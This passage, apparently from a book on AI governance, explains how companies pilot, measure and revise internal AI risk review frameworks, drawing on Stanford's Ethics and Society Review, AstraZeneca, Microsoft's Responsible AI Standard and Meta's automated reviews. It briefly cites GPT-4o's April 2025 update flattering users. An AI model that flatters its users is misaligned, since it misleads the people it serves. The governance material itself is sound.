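- Do reviewers spot real risks? They can miss a dangerous product or raise the alarm about a harmless one, so the pilot has to count both mistakes.
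- Do different reviewers reach the same decision about the same product? If they don't, a product's fate depends on who happened to be free that week.
- What does a review cost? The total includes the reviewers' hours, the product team's hours and any delay to the launch.
- Do product teams act on the findings? An excellent finding achieves nothing if Karen Holt files it and ships anyway.

A difference of a few hours per review can change how many reviewers a company needs. The invented company in the triage example sends 1,180 cases a year to its reviewers. It needs about eight full-time reviewers if each review takes 12 hours, and about thirteen if each takes 20.

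### Three pilot designs

Re-reviewing past products is the quickest way to run a pilot, because the company already knows how they turned out. Suppose it picks 40 past launches, 10 of which caused serious harm, and gives a panel only the information available just before each launch. The panel escalates 8 of the 10 harmful products and 6 of the other 30. Because the sample includes only ten harmful products, the true share of harmful products the panel would escalate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent.

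Some of the six apparent false alarms may also have been correct. A reviewer is right to object to a product with a 1 in 10 chance of emptying customers' accounts, even though it will probably turn out fine. Someone should read the panel's reasons for those six objections before counting them as mistakes. This design also can't show whether product teams would act on the findings, because the launches have already happened.

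In a shadow review, reviewers assess a product that is about to launch, and the company records their decision without binding the product team to it. Nobody knows the outcome yet, so hindsight can't help the reviewers. The pilot also gives a realistic picture of how much work a review takes, since reviewers have to chase busy engineers for answers. But serious harm is rare. If 1 launch in 100 is high-risk, a pilot that covers 60 launches has about a 55 per cent chance of including no high-risk launch. People may also behave differently when nothing depends on the result. The product team might fill in the form in ten minutes, and a reviewer might object more freely to a launch they can't delay.

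Shadow reviews also raise an ethical problem. If a reviewer discovers that the bill-paying assistant will send money to criminals, the company can't let the launch go ahead just to preserve the experiment. The pilot's plan should list the harms that end the shadow review and that reviewers must report immediately to someone who can stop the launch.

Only the design that makes reviews binding for a few teams properly tests whether teams act on the findings, because Holt now has a reason to argue, comply, escalate or avoid the review. The company could randomly choose six of twelve teams to start now and have the other six start in half a year. If the first six fix more problems before launch, the reviews are a likely reason. But with only twelve teams, one unusually careful manager could account for the difference, so this would only begin to measure counterfactual influence (the difference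 between what the company released and what it would have released without the review).

A company with enough time should probably use all three designs, starting with past products. That way, it can find and fix confusing questions on the form before reviewing a product that is about to launch.

### Choosing the cases and the people

A pilot needs easy, hard and disputed cases. Easy cases, such as a new icon or an app that publishes users' home addresses, show whether reviewers deal with obvious matters quickly and correctly. Hard cases contain a danger that no single function can see, such as misread bills that customers approve without checking. Disputed cases are launches that divided sensible people at the time. The company should report the results for each kind separately, because otherwise it could raise its scores just by adding easy cases.

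Volunteers are convenient for a pilot because they don't need persuading. All 21 Australian government agencies that tested a draft AI impact assessment tool in late 2024 had volunteered, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Testing an impact assessment tool for AI use cases*. Volunteers can tell a company a lot about whether a form makes sense, but they are less useful for predicting how everyone else will behave, because people who volunteer for a risk review probably care more about risk, have more time and have less to hide.

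Suppose 30 per cent of a company's teams would volunteer for a pilot, and these teams would act on 80 per cent of findings, while the rest would act on 40 per cent. In a pilot with only volunteers, teams would act on 80 per cent of findings. Once the company extended the framework to every team, the rate would be 52 per cent, assuming each team received about the same number of findings.

Drawing teams at random avoids most of this problem, especially if the draw includes teams with tight deadlines. The choice of reviewers can cause the same problem. If the framework's designers do all the reviewing in the pilot, the company learns only how well the framework works when its keenest and best-informed users apply it.

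Hindsight also makes the results of re-reviews look better than they should. Anyone assessing OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o today would check for flattery straight away, but the testers at the time had only a vague sense that something was wrong. To limit this effect, the company can remove product names, recruit reviewers who weren't involved, and avoid telling them how many of the cases went wrong. It can also ask reviewers afterwards which products they recognised, and exclude their assessments of those products from the results.

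Removing the names from past cases doesn't make the pilot a fair test if the framework was written with those cases in mind. After a scandal about a product that flatters its users, a company will naturally add a question about flattery to its form, and reviewers using the form will then flag that product every time. The company should therefore withhold some past cases from the people who write the framework, so that the pilot can test it on problems it wasn't written to catch.

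### Whether two panels agree

Suppose that two panels separately judge the same 40 past cases, and each decides whether to escalate a product or clear it:

| | Panel B escalates | Panel B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A escalates | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Panel A clears | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 15 | 25 | 40 |

The panels agree on 30 of the 40 cases, or 75 per cent. But they would agree on many cases even if they decided at random, just as two people tossing coins often get the same side. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

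Each panel escalates 15 of 40 cases and clears 25. If each picked its cases at random, the calculation would be:

- chance that both escalate: 15/40 × 15/40 = 0.141
- chance that both clear: 25/40 × 25/40 = 0.391
- total agreement by chance: 0.141 + 0.391 = 0.531 (after rounding)
- kappa: (0.75 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531) = 0.219 / 0.469, or about 0.47

Chance alone would produce agreement on about 21 cases. The panels agreed on 30, about 9 more than expected by chance, and the maximum possible was about 19 more than chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

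Kappa depends strongly on the mix of cases. If both panels had escalated the same 2 cases and cleared the same 28, and each had escalated a different 5 of the other 10, raw agreement would again be 75 per cent. But kappa would be only 0.13, because two panels that clear nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. A company therefore shouldn't compare kappa from a pilot full of difficult cases with kappa from ordinary work. Kappa is also imprecise with 40 cases, and the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.47 runs from roughly 0.18 to 0.75.

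Kappa also doesn't show that either panel is right, since both could overlook the same danger.

The ten split decisions are often more useful than the score. If Panel A escalated a product because it stores health data, and Panel B hadn't noticed the health data, the form needs a better question. If both panels noticed it but disagreed about how much it mattered, a better form won't help, and the company has to decide which risks it will accept.

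### Deciding in advance when to expand, revise or stop

The people who built the framework want it to succeed, much as Holt wants her product to launch. If they set the pass mark after seeing the results, they may well choose one that the framework has already passed. The company should write down its criteria before the pilot starts, and give the decision to someone who didn't design the framework. The criteria might look like this:

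- Expand if reviewers escalate at least 8 of the 10 harmful past products and no more than 6 of the other 30, a typical review takes 12 hours or less, and teams meet at least 80 per cent of their launch conditions on time.
- Revise and repeat the pilot if the framework misses one of these targets and the records suggest a cause, such as a question that half the teams misread.
- Stop if reviewers still miss half of the harmful products after a revision, or if reviews twice hold up an urgent security fix.

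The numbers are a matter of judgement, and a company that makes insulin pumps should accept more false alarms than one that makes card games. The criteria should also cover harm from the pilot itself, which is why the last criterion mentions security fixes. A repeated pilot needs new cases, because a framework revised to fix its mistakes on 40 old products will do better on those 40.

A pilot can be too small to show whether the framework meets its target. If the company had required a kappa of at least 0.6, the two panels' result of 0.47 would have missed the target, but the true figure could easily be above 0.6. The company would need to judge about 160 cases instead of 40 to halve the interval's width.

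### The Stanford pilot

Stanford University ran a well-documented trial of a review framework, though it covered research proposals rather than products. Under US rules, university ethics boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's results. Stanford set up an Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to consider them. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe its first year in *ESR*. They helped create the process, so they were partly assessing their own work. In that first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals for AI research, 6 for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants.

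The university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, wouldn't release a grant until the researchers had completed the review. This removed much of the bias that comes from relying on volunteers, because researchers with no interest in ethics still wanted the money. Some bias remained, since a few participants said they had applied partly because of the review.

Each team submitted a statement of at least a page. It had to describe the project's risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. It also had to set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how the research design followed those principles. The organisers had added this second requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

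The institute first judged the proposals on their merits and sent the panel only those it wanted to fund. The panel's professors came from nine departments, including computer science, medicine, philosophy and anthropology. At least two of them read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They wrote comments and privately scored their level of concern from 1 to 5, and the panel met to discuss the most worrying cases.

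The panel gave every team comments and required replies from all 6 large projects and 10 of the 35 seed projects, 3 of which went through more than one round. One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel pointed out that a tutor designed to keep students engaged might focus on those most likely to stay and neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers promised to work with experts on educational equity and to test the system with diverse groups of students.

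The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals, although at least one member had wanted to veto several. The institute kept the final decision.

On 26 of the 35 seed projects, panel members raised ethical issues that the researchers hadn't mentioned. Most of the research had barely begun, so this doesn't show that the added risks were real.

The organisers then surveyed the leaders of the 35 seed projects and heard back from 23 of the projects. In 58 per cent of responses, the researcher said the review had influenced the project's design. The published version of the study, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent, which is consistent with 15 of 26 responses. Among researchers who had gone back and forth with the panel, the figure was 67 per cent, but they came from ten projects at most. All respondents were willing to go through the review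 again, although 37 per cent of those who hadn't needed to reply to the panel would do it only if required.

The organisers also arranged interviews with 16 researchers from 15 projects, and these give a more cautious picture:

- Four researchers named concrete changes. One changed the guiding question of a project on buildings and well-being so that privacy came first, and another changed how the team worked with local experts.
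- Six were at too early a stage to name a change but expected the review to influence their work.
- Five saw no change.
- One said the review could have changed the project, but the panel's advice was about data that the team had already collected.

Researchers can more easily tick a box saying a review influenced them than say what they did differently. The number who changed something because of the review is probably between four, who could name a change, and ten, who either could or expected to. We also don't know how these researchers would have designed their projects without the review, because the organisers didn't measure their attitudes or habits beforehand. Researchers who hope for another grant also have some reason to answer favourably.

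The pilot didn't establish whether different panels would agree. The kappa of 0.96 that Bernstein and colleagues report measures how consistently two of them labelled the themes in the statements and comments. They write that a study of the panel's own consistency would still help.

The pilot exposed faults in the review process. In 14 of the 35 seed statements, researchers discussed matters such as participants' consent, which the ordinary ethics board already covers. Panel members tended to criticise proposals, although the organisers wanted them to coach researchers. Researchers complained that the instructions were vague, and one said the panel hadn't helped with "figuring out how important a particular ethical concern is". The second year's instructions included a list of common issues with examples of how to address them.

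A company may not get the same results. A professor whose project hasn't started can change its main question in an afternoon, while a product team may have a year of finished code and a launch date. The professor can also look for money elsewhere, so the panel has less power than a reviewer who can veto a launch. Stanford kept the review going, and by November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals, over 250 researchers and $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024). The process was practical enough to last, but those totals don't measure how much harm it prevented.

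### A workshop inside a startup

The Stanford interviews took place too early to follow most changes into practice. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) followed a few changes into practice at a startup that makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers. The startup had about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers was also its AI governance officer, which gave the researchers unusual access and a professional stake in the result.

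One startup's pilot used 14 requirements drawn from parts of the EU AI Act, covering matters such as logging, human oversight and technical documentation. None of its products counted as high-risk under the Act, so the startup was preparing for rules that might apply later. In a 90-minute workshop in November 2025, seven developers and a product owner split into three groups, wrote down what they already did about each requirement and suggested what else they could do. Then they placed the suggestions on a chart by impact and effort.

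The developers gave high ratings to requirements that helped users or made their own work easier. They thought technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management took a lot of effort for little benefit. This matters for anyone piloting a review framework because formal risk management is the requirement most like a review, and the developers thought it mainly served auditors.

Participants completed surveys before and after the workshop. One wrote afterwards that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil", but seven of the eight still agreed that it competed with product quality for time and resources. Participants were asked for their names on the forms, and the colleague who ran the workshop was responsible for governance, so some of the favourable answers may have been given out of politeness. An outside researcher helped run the session and took independent notes,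 which was a sensible precaution, but the survey still wasn't anonymous.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos then tracked work on three requirements for eight weeks:

| Requirement | What staff did | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs of what the AI does | Installed monitoring software | About 32 | Staff can trace errors that customers report, but the logs don't identify which person used the system |
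| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Checked the chatbot's name, icon and opening message | About 2 | The existing design was sufficient, so nothing changed |
| Document the system | Interviewed developers and drew diagrams of its structure | About 8 | The diagrams meet part of the requirement, and developers saw negligible benefit beyond compliance |

Only the logging work changed the company's software, and the developers already wanted better logs for finding faults. Even so, when they had trouble on the first day, the chief technology officer allowed just one more day because a customer deadline was close. The researchers chose these three to illustrate different situations, so we can't tell from the table how many of the 14 requirements the company will meet.

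This trial tested a way to put rules into practice rather than a full internal risk review, since the developers assessed their own product and nobody made a launch decision. But its tracking method is worth copying. A few weeks after each finding, someone can record what the team did, how long it took and whether the team would have done the work anyway.

### An ethics audit at AstraZeneca

Large companies face further problems, as the drug company AstraZeneca found when it commissioned an audit of how well it followed its own AI principles. Mökander and Floridi (2022) observed the company for 12 months and interviewed 18 people for *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one person, even though nobody tested any AI systems.

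AstraZeneca had no complete list of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business to select projects for close study. That could distort a pilot much as relying on volunteers could. Staff also meant different things by "risk". Researchers tended to think of harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. A review panel from one group might disagree with a panel from the other about a product, even if they agreed on the facts.

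Mökander and Floridi found that the approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and set up new procedures. They didn't measure whether the audit changed any AI system. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral research. Product teams may likewise change how they work to prepare for a pilot, then go back to their old habits when it ends. A company could check by revisiting a few teams unannounced six months later.

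## Revising the framework after expert feedback and use

A pilot can show that a company's review framework misses dangerous products without showing how to fix the framework. If reviewers cleared a payment app that later emptied people's accounts, they may not know which question would have exposed the problem, but a fraud investigator might know straight away. In an expert feedback round, a company makes a structured request for specialists' comments on a draft framework and then revises it.

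### Running an expert feedback round

Suppose the company behind the invented bill-paying assistant drafts this clause: "Products that move customers' money must include suitable protection against mistakes." If it asks ten experts what they think, most will probably say the clause looks sensible, because "suitable protection" is hard to object to. The company would learn more by asking how the clause applies to particular cases, such as whether it would have made Karen Holt's team change the approval screen, or whether it covers an app that automatically renews a gym membership. If three experts answer yes to one of these questions and seven answer no, the clause needs rewriting, even if all ten like it.

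The experts should know about different kinds of harm, and some should be people who will have to follow the rules. For this clause, the company might invite a debt adviser, a fraud investigator, a payments engineer and a product manager working to a deadline. It should also invite someone who thinks the framework is a waste of time. If the organisers invite only people they know, the group may share the organisers' blind spots.

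A rule of thumb in design research is that five people will find over 80 per cent of a product's usability problems. This holds if each person independently notices about 30 per cent of them, since 1 − 0.7⁵ is 0.83. But five experts have only a 41 per cent chance of spotting a danger that one expert in ten would notice, and raising that chance to 90 per cent would take 22. It takes less effort to work out who would notice the danger and invite that person.

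The experts should send their views in writing before they meet, because otherwise the first or most senior speaker may sway the rest. The meeting can then concentrate on their disagreements. Afterwards the company records what it did with each comment and shows the experts the record:

| Comment | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Debt adviser: ask which bills the product pays first | Accepted | Missing the rent does far more harm than missing a card payment |
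| Fraud investigator: require a two-week user study for every release | Refused | Most releases don't affect payments, and 300 extra studies a year would take about 13 more researchers |
| Product manager: drop the test on handwritten bills | Refused for now | Nobody knows how often the assistant misreads them |

A company can refuse some comments, since accepting all of them would produce a form that people don't finish. Finally, the company tries the revised clause on past cases, including some the experts haven't seen, because a change that fixes one case can easily cause problems in another.

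### Open comment, co-design and the Delphi method

In an open comment period, a company publishes a draft and lets anyone respond. Microsoft did something similar in June 2022, when it published its impact assessment template with an address for feedback. Open comment costs little and can bring up objections that the company's own staff wouldn't raise. That month the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman told a journalist that Microsoft's new rules lacked requirements for audit trails, independent oversight and public reporting of incidents, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft’s new moves in responsible AI*. An internal working group might well not have proposed independent oversight of its own company. But the people who respond are those with time and strong opinions, and they may know little about how the company works.

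In a co-design workshop, the people who will use a form help rewrite it. This is a good way to find confusing questions and fit the form into a team's working week. It is a less good way to decide how strict the rules should be, because the participants will have to follow them.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, suits questions of judgement. Experts answer a question without knowing who else is answering. An organiser summarises their answers and reasons, and the experts answer again, usually for two or three rounds. Suppose a company asks seven experts how often a payment product may misread a bill before it needs a full review. Their first answers range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50,000, with a median of 1 in 1,000. The summary includes one expert's point that a single wrong payment can cause a tenant to lose their home. In the second round,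 the median falls to 1 in 5,000.

Because the answers are anonymous, a junior engineer's good argument can count for as much as a vice president's. But experts may also move towards the middle because they are tired of the exercise, so agreement doesn't prove that they are right. If they still disagree after three rounds, the company should report the disagreement instead of just an average. The method also works poorly for redesigning a form, because people need to point at the form and argue about it together.

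### What experts can't tell a company

Experts can judge whether a review form includes the right questions, but not whether a team close to launch will answer them properly or copy the answers from its last form.

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) recount in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* that several airline crashes in the 1980s led researchers to study how pilots used their checklists. Pilots were skipping items, or bundling several together, when they thought other checks already covered them, and some of the skipped items were critical. Airlines had also seldom adapted the manufacturers' checklists to their own ways of working.

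Asking staff about a form also doesn't reliably show how they will use it, because people are bad at predicting what they will do under pressure. Of the 161 studies of responsible AI work that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. A company can check how staff use its form by counting how many answers match the previous form word for word, and by comparing a few completed forms with the products they describe.

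### A fairness checklist and what teams did with it

When Madaio and colleagues designed a checklist for finding and reducing unfairness in AI systems, they wanted to avoid the mistake made in aviation. Their work predates today's chatbots, but it is an unusually clear record of how feedback changed a draft.

The researchers began by interviewing 14 practitioners about how they dealt with unfairness and what they wanted from a checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drafted a checklist that covered six stages of a product's life, from the first idea to changes after launch, with six to fourteen items for each. They then held two rounds of 90-minute workshops, with 19 people in the first and 21 in the second. Participants used sticky notes to suggest changes, additions and removals, and put coloured dots beside items that would be especially easy or hard.

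After the first round, the researchers revised the checklist and drew storyboards of teams using it well and badly. The second group discussed the storyboards, and the researchers then revised the checklist again. In total, 48 people from 12 technology companies took part in the interviews and workshops.

One result was a set of suggested "pause points", moments when teams already stop work and could go through the items for that stage. The researchers also included items at every stage on consulting the people a system might affect, although most participants thought this would be difficult. That seems a sensible way to treat feedback, because a task that users find hard may still be necessary.

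The checklist sets no pass marks, which suited participants who feared that teams would game them. But the lack of pass marks can also leave teams unsure how to act on a question, as Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) found when they returned to the checklist and interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*. One interviewee loved a question about whom a system would give power to or take power from, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?"

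Only three of the 13 had used this checklist before, so most described how they would adapt it, not how they had. One wanted to break it into modules that a team could use in any order, and preferred to add such questions to existing reviews to avoid "review fatigue". Another, who had used a different ethics checklist in healthcare, described going through it at a project's first meeting and adding items on matters such as patient privacy.

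Participants mostly expected product managers to adapt the checklist, but they were unsure who should judge whether a team had completed an item, or whether the project could then go ahead. One said that nobody clearly owned the checklist, so it didn't develop. The follow-up also cites a team that adapted a form from one dataset for use with another. The original form left out sections that turned out to matter for the second dataset, and the adapted one left them out too. A company could let teams add questions freely but require the framework's owner to approve any deletion.

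According to Microsoft, many of the checklist's elements became requirements in the 2022 version of the company's Responsible AI Standard, the rules its staff must follow when building AI systems. It probably helped that three of the study's four authors worked at Microsoft Research and the fourth was an intern there. This is evidence that a feedback process can change a company's rules, but it doesn't show whether the new rules made any product fairer.

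### Five versions of a report template

A later project had a similar aim but used shorter sessions and more revisions. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) based their template on the EU AI Act and two sets of voluntary guidance. They developed the first version with two compliance experts. They then showed successive drafts to 14 AI practitioners and six more compliance experts in individual half-hour sessions, and revised the template after each batch of three to six people.

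| Draft | Main complaint | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It asked too little about how a system performs in real use | Added a section on evaluation during development, deployment and use |
| 2 | The intended use and its limits were unclear | Split the use into purpose, capability, domain, user and people affected, and added limitations such as foreseeable misuse |
| 3 | It didn't cover who was responsible, and it had no clear way to sort the risks | Added a section on governance, and grouped risks by whether they come from the technology, from people's interaction with it or from its wider effects |
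| 4 | People needed more help to fill it in | Wrote 32 plain statements to prompt for the information |

Revision stopped at the fifth version because the sessions were no longer producing important new comments. The third change shows why a company needs both compliance experts and the people they advise. Laws and standards sort risks by who is affected, such as individuals, groups and society. One compliance expert had tried these categories with product teams, who found them "too complicated and too remote" from how they thought about their business.

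To test the template, Bogucka and colleagues used it to report on an app that monitors how employees behave in meetings. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts compared the report with one in a more generic format. They rated the new report as more complete and broader in scope, but found both reports easy to follow.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper describes the evaluators as new, but its tables list eight practitioners whose roles and ages almost exactly match those of the first eight co-designers. If they are the same people, they were judging a template they had helped to write. The evaluators also read finished reports instead of filling in a template themselves, and then rated how easy the templates would be to complete. Six of them wanted software to help fill in the templates, which suggests that a busy team might find the template a burden.

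### How Microsoft has revised its Standard

Microsoft has been revising its Standard for seven years. The first internal version dates from autumn 2019, and the company ran a phased pilot with 10 engineering groups and two customer-facing teams (Microsoft, 2021). Microsoft reported that the pilot teams liked the examples. But the company concluded that the first version was vague, according to *Ethical AI 2.0*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

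A core group of more than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers, engineers and other specialists wrote the second version, which came out in June 2022. It breaks each broad principle, such as accountability, into goals, and each goal into steps that a team must take.

Some of the new rules responded to problems with products. Microsoft (2022) cites a March 2020 academic study that found speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. Microsoft realised that its tests before release hadn't covered enough of the variety in people's speech. It brought in a sociolinguist, set out to collect more varied data, and wrote the lessons into the Standard's fairness requirements.

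A review of one product also led Microsoft to change the rules for another. In response to a review of a tool that imitates a person's voice, the company restricted who could buy the tool, defined acceptable uses and added technical checks to confirm that the speaker had taken part. In 2022 it decided to apply similar controls to facial recognition.

When generative AI arrived, Microsoft added to the Standard instead of rewriting it. It issued requirements for generative AI in 2023, and in 2024 and 2025 it added guidance on subjects such as systems that remember their users and agents that operate a computer. Additions like these are quick to write, but they accumulate, and by 2025 a team building an agent with a memory might have had to consult the 2022 Standard, the 2023 requirements and separate guidance on memory and agents.

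The 2026 redesign puts the rules into a single structure. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on it, and the company analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. The new Standard distinguishes between AI models, the platforms that developers build on, and finished applications. For the first time, it also includes a chapter on deploying AI applications made by other companies.

The first core requirement is that the team "know" its technology, which means determining whether any of the technology's capabilities or uses need further assessment. If any do, the team must also meet the relevant scenario requirements. Those for open-ended conversation, for example, include techniques to prevent the system from acting like a person and limits that help users avoid becoming emotionally entangled with it, with stronger protection for young people.

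This split should make updates easier. Suppose a company has 2,000 AI products, of which 100 remember their users, and it discovers a new way to plant false memories in them. If the rules on memory are a separate module, the company can rewrite that module and recheck only those 100 products. If the rules are scattered through a general rulebook, someone has to find every relevant sentence, and the teams behind all 2,000 products have to work out whether the change affects them.

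The disadvantage is that a product gets the right rules only if someone recognises which scenarios it falls under. A shopping assistant that slowly turns into a companion for lonely customers could miss the rules on sensitive conversations, because its team still thinks of it as a shopping assistant. Two modules can also conflict, for example if one requires detailed logs of an agent's actions and another requires personal conversations to be deleted quickly. The company should therefore test each new module on products that fall under several scenarios.

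### Turning new risks and incidents into rules

Microsoft's Emerging Technologies programme gives teams early guidance on new capabilities such as memory. Microsoft says the new Standard makes it easier for this guidance to inform core or scenario requirements. Memory seems to have followed roughly this route. Microsoft issued guidance on it, refined its policies using findings from a workshop with several kinds of participants, and now covers it in the rules on sensitive conversations.

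Starting with guidance makes sense because a company that writes detailed rules for something it has barely seen will probably get them wrong. But teams can ignore guidance more easily than rules. Giving each piece of guidance an expiry date would force someone to decide whether to turn it into a rule, rewrite it or drop it.

Companies also write new rules in response to incidents. In 2025 Microsoft wrote formal plans for responding to 13 types of AI incident, and its security response centre processed more than 11,000 submissions. The company says it is expanding the processes it uses to apply lessons from this work to its policies and safeguards.

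Not every incident calls for a new rule. Suppose the bill-paying assistant pays a fake invoice. If the framework already required a test with fake invoices and Holt's team skipped it, a duplicate rule won't help, and the company should find out why nobody noticed the missing test. If the rule covered only invoices that arrive by email, and this one came by text message, the company should widen the rule. Requests for exceptions are also informative. If eight out of ten teams ask to skip the same clause, the clause may be badly written, or the teams may all be under the same pressure to launch.

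### Telling a correction from a weakening

A frequently revised framework needs version control. Each version should have a number, a start date and a list of changes, and every case file should record which version applied. Otherwise, someone investigating an incident in 2028 could blame a reviewer for breaking a rule that didn't exist when the review was done in 2026.

Version control records what changed, but not whether the change was a good idea. When OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework as one of its models came close to a critical threshold, it had a respectable reason, but a company could also rewrite a rule simply because the rule was about to stop a launch. A correction makes the framework better at telling dangerous products from harmless ones, or cheaper to run without missing more of the dangerous ones. A weakening lets more dangerous products through. A change should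 count as a correction only if it passes three checks:

- The company has recorded a reason that would still make sense if no launch were at stake.
- Someone has rerun old cases under the new rule, and it doesn't miss serious problems that the old rule caught.
- Someone other than the product team, and outside its chain of command, has approved the change.

Suppose Holt's team now wants the assistant to pay small bills without asking customers first. The launch is nine days away, but the framework requires a two-week user study for any release that changes how a product moves money. Priya Nair, who runs consumer payments, proposes requiring the study only for payments above $500. The reason she records is that "studies of small payments take too long".

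That reason describes the cost of the studies, but doesn't explain why small payments are safe. The company then applies Nair's rule to its 12 past releases of this kind. All 12 had a study, and four of the studies found a serious problem. Eight of the releases would have skipped the study under the rule, including three of the four with serious problems, because most of the bills that customers failed to check were for less than $100. Nair also wants to approve the change herself, although she is responsible for the product. The proposal fails all three checks.

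The deadline doesn't prove that the old rule was right, though. People often notice a bad rule only when it gets in their way, and some of those studies may have been a waste of time. A reviewer suggests instead that a team can skip the study if an earlier one covered the same approval screen and the team hasn't changed when or how the product pays, because a second study would test the same thing again. This rule would have let five of the 12 past releases skip the study, saving ten weeks of work, and none of the five had a serious problem. The head of the central risk office, who doesn't report to Nair, approves the change.

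Five cases without a serious problem are still weak evidence. Even if 45 per cent of such releases had serious problems, the company would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in five. So for the first year, the company should keep running the study on a random sample of the releases that qualify to skip it. Holt's release doesn't qualify, because it removes the approval screen altogether. Her team has to run the study, which will delay the launch by at least five days.

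## Automating the review

Holt's team has to wait for a study because only people can show how customers behave. Much of the rest of a review is reading, form-filling and looking up rules, and companies are handing more of that work to software. It can take over five tasks: filling in the case file, finding the rules that apply, triaging cases, proposing mitigations and making the decision.

### What a mistake costs in each task

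Software can fill in the case file by reading the design documents and the code. Suppose it relies on an old document and writes that the bill-paying assistant deletes emails after 30 days, when the code keeps them for a year. Everyone who uses the file later will start from the wrong number. Holt's team knows the product well enough to correct the mistake, but has more reason to correct errors that make the assistant look dangerous than errors that make it look safe.

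When software lists the rules that apply to a product, including an irrelevant one does little damage, because the team will complain and a lawyer can remove it in ten minutes. But if the software leaves out a rule on payments, nobody may notice, since people rarely check a list for what is missing. Finding the applicable rules is still probably the easiest task to test, because lawyers can usually agree on which rules apply and the company can compare their list with the software's.

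When software triages products for review, a false alarm wastes a reviewer's day. If the software clears a dangerous product, no reviewer sees it, and even a large audit of cleared cases may miss the mistake.

A poor suggestion for a mitigation does little harm if an expert treats it as one idea among several. A sensible measure that doesn't fit the problem is more dangerous, because a busy reviewer might accept it and stop looking for one that does. For example, encrypting customers' bank details is a good idea, but it won't stop the assistant from paying $500 instead of $50.

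If software also makes the decision, a mistake can reach customers without anyone checking it first. It may also be unclear who is responsible, because a named person has to accept the risk and software can't do that. A company that automates approvals should at least name an executive who is accountable for them.

### How Meta automated its reviews

Until 2025, people did nearly all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews, and product teams couldn't release an update to billions of users until risk assessors approved it, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the US broadcaster NPR.

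Meta's privacy reviewers began to lose power before the automation plan became public. In February 2025, the news site The Information reported on a company memo about the privacy teams. According to TipRanks, the teams would have less authority to delay launches, and Meta would revisit earlier decisions because some practices had become "risk-averse".

The plan became public in May through internal documents leaked to NPR. Meta intended to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements. People would no longer review projects by default, but would still review some, such as those that posed new risks or whose teams wanted more feedback. The documents also show that Meta was considering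 automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

Meta's public statements sounded more cautious. The company told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". When Fortune (2025) asked about the details NPR had reported, Meta neither confirmed nor denied them. CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees* reports that Rob Sherman, who leads Meta's work on privacy compliance and AI policy, wrote in June that an internal tool flagged the legal and policy requirements for a product but didn't make decisions about risk.

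If Sherman and the leaked slide were describing the same tool, both accounts could be true. In that case, the software lists the requirements, the team confirms that it has met them, and the product ships. Neither the software nor anyone outside the team assesses whether the residual risk is tolerable, so the product has gone through triage but not an internal risk review.

Meta cut jobs on its risk team in October 2025. Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told risk staff in a memo that "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did". *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Business Insider obtained the memo and that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the cuts. Protti didn't give a number. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) attributes the figure of more than 100 to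 the New York Times. CPO Magazine attributes it to several people inside the company and says that some of the 100 were moving to other jobs. It's hard to judge how deep the cuts were without knowing the size of the whole risk team.

The Week also reports that AI would review low-risk updates and people would audit them later, while people would still review anything with "high or novel risk". It mentions reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing down products. But AI may not explain all of the cuts. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* notes that the published parts of the memo mention automation rather than AI. Meta had hired heavily and grown quickly, so it may also have been simplifying processes that had needed too many people.

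In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Meta's own account from March 2026, Protti says the company has turned its privacy review into a company-wide Risk Review, which also covers safety and security and handles tens of thousands of reviews a year. Software fills in documents, finds requirements, scans product proposals for problems and suggests solutions. In most cases AI does a first pass and experts check its work for accuracy.

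Protti doesn't say whether an expert checks every case before launch or only a sample. If experts check only a sample, some of those tens of thousands of "reviews" are triage decisions, and the total isn't comparable with Microsoft's 2,500.

### The case for automation

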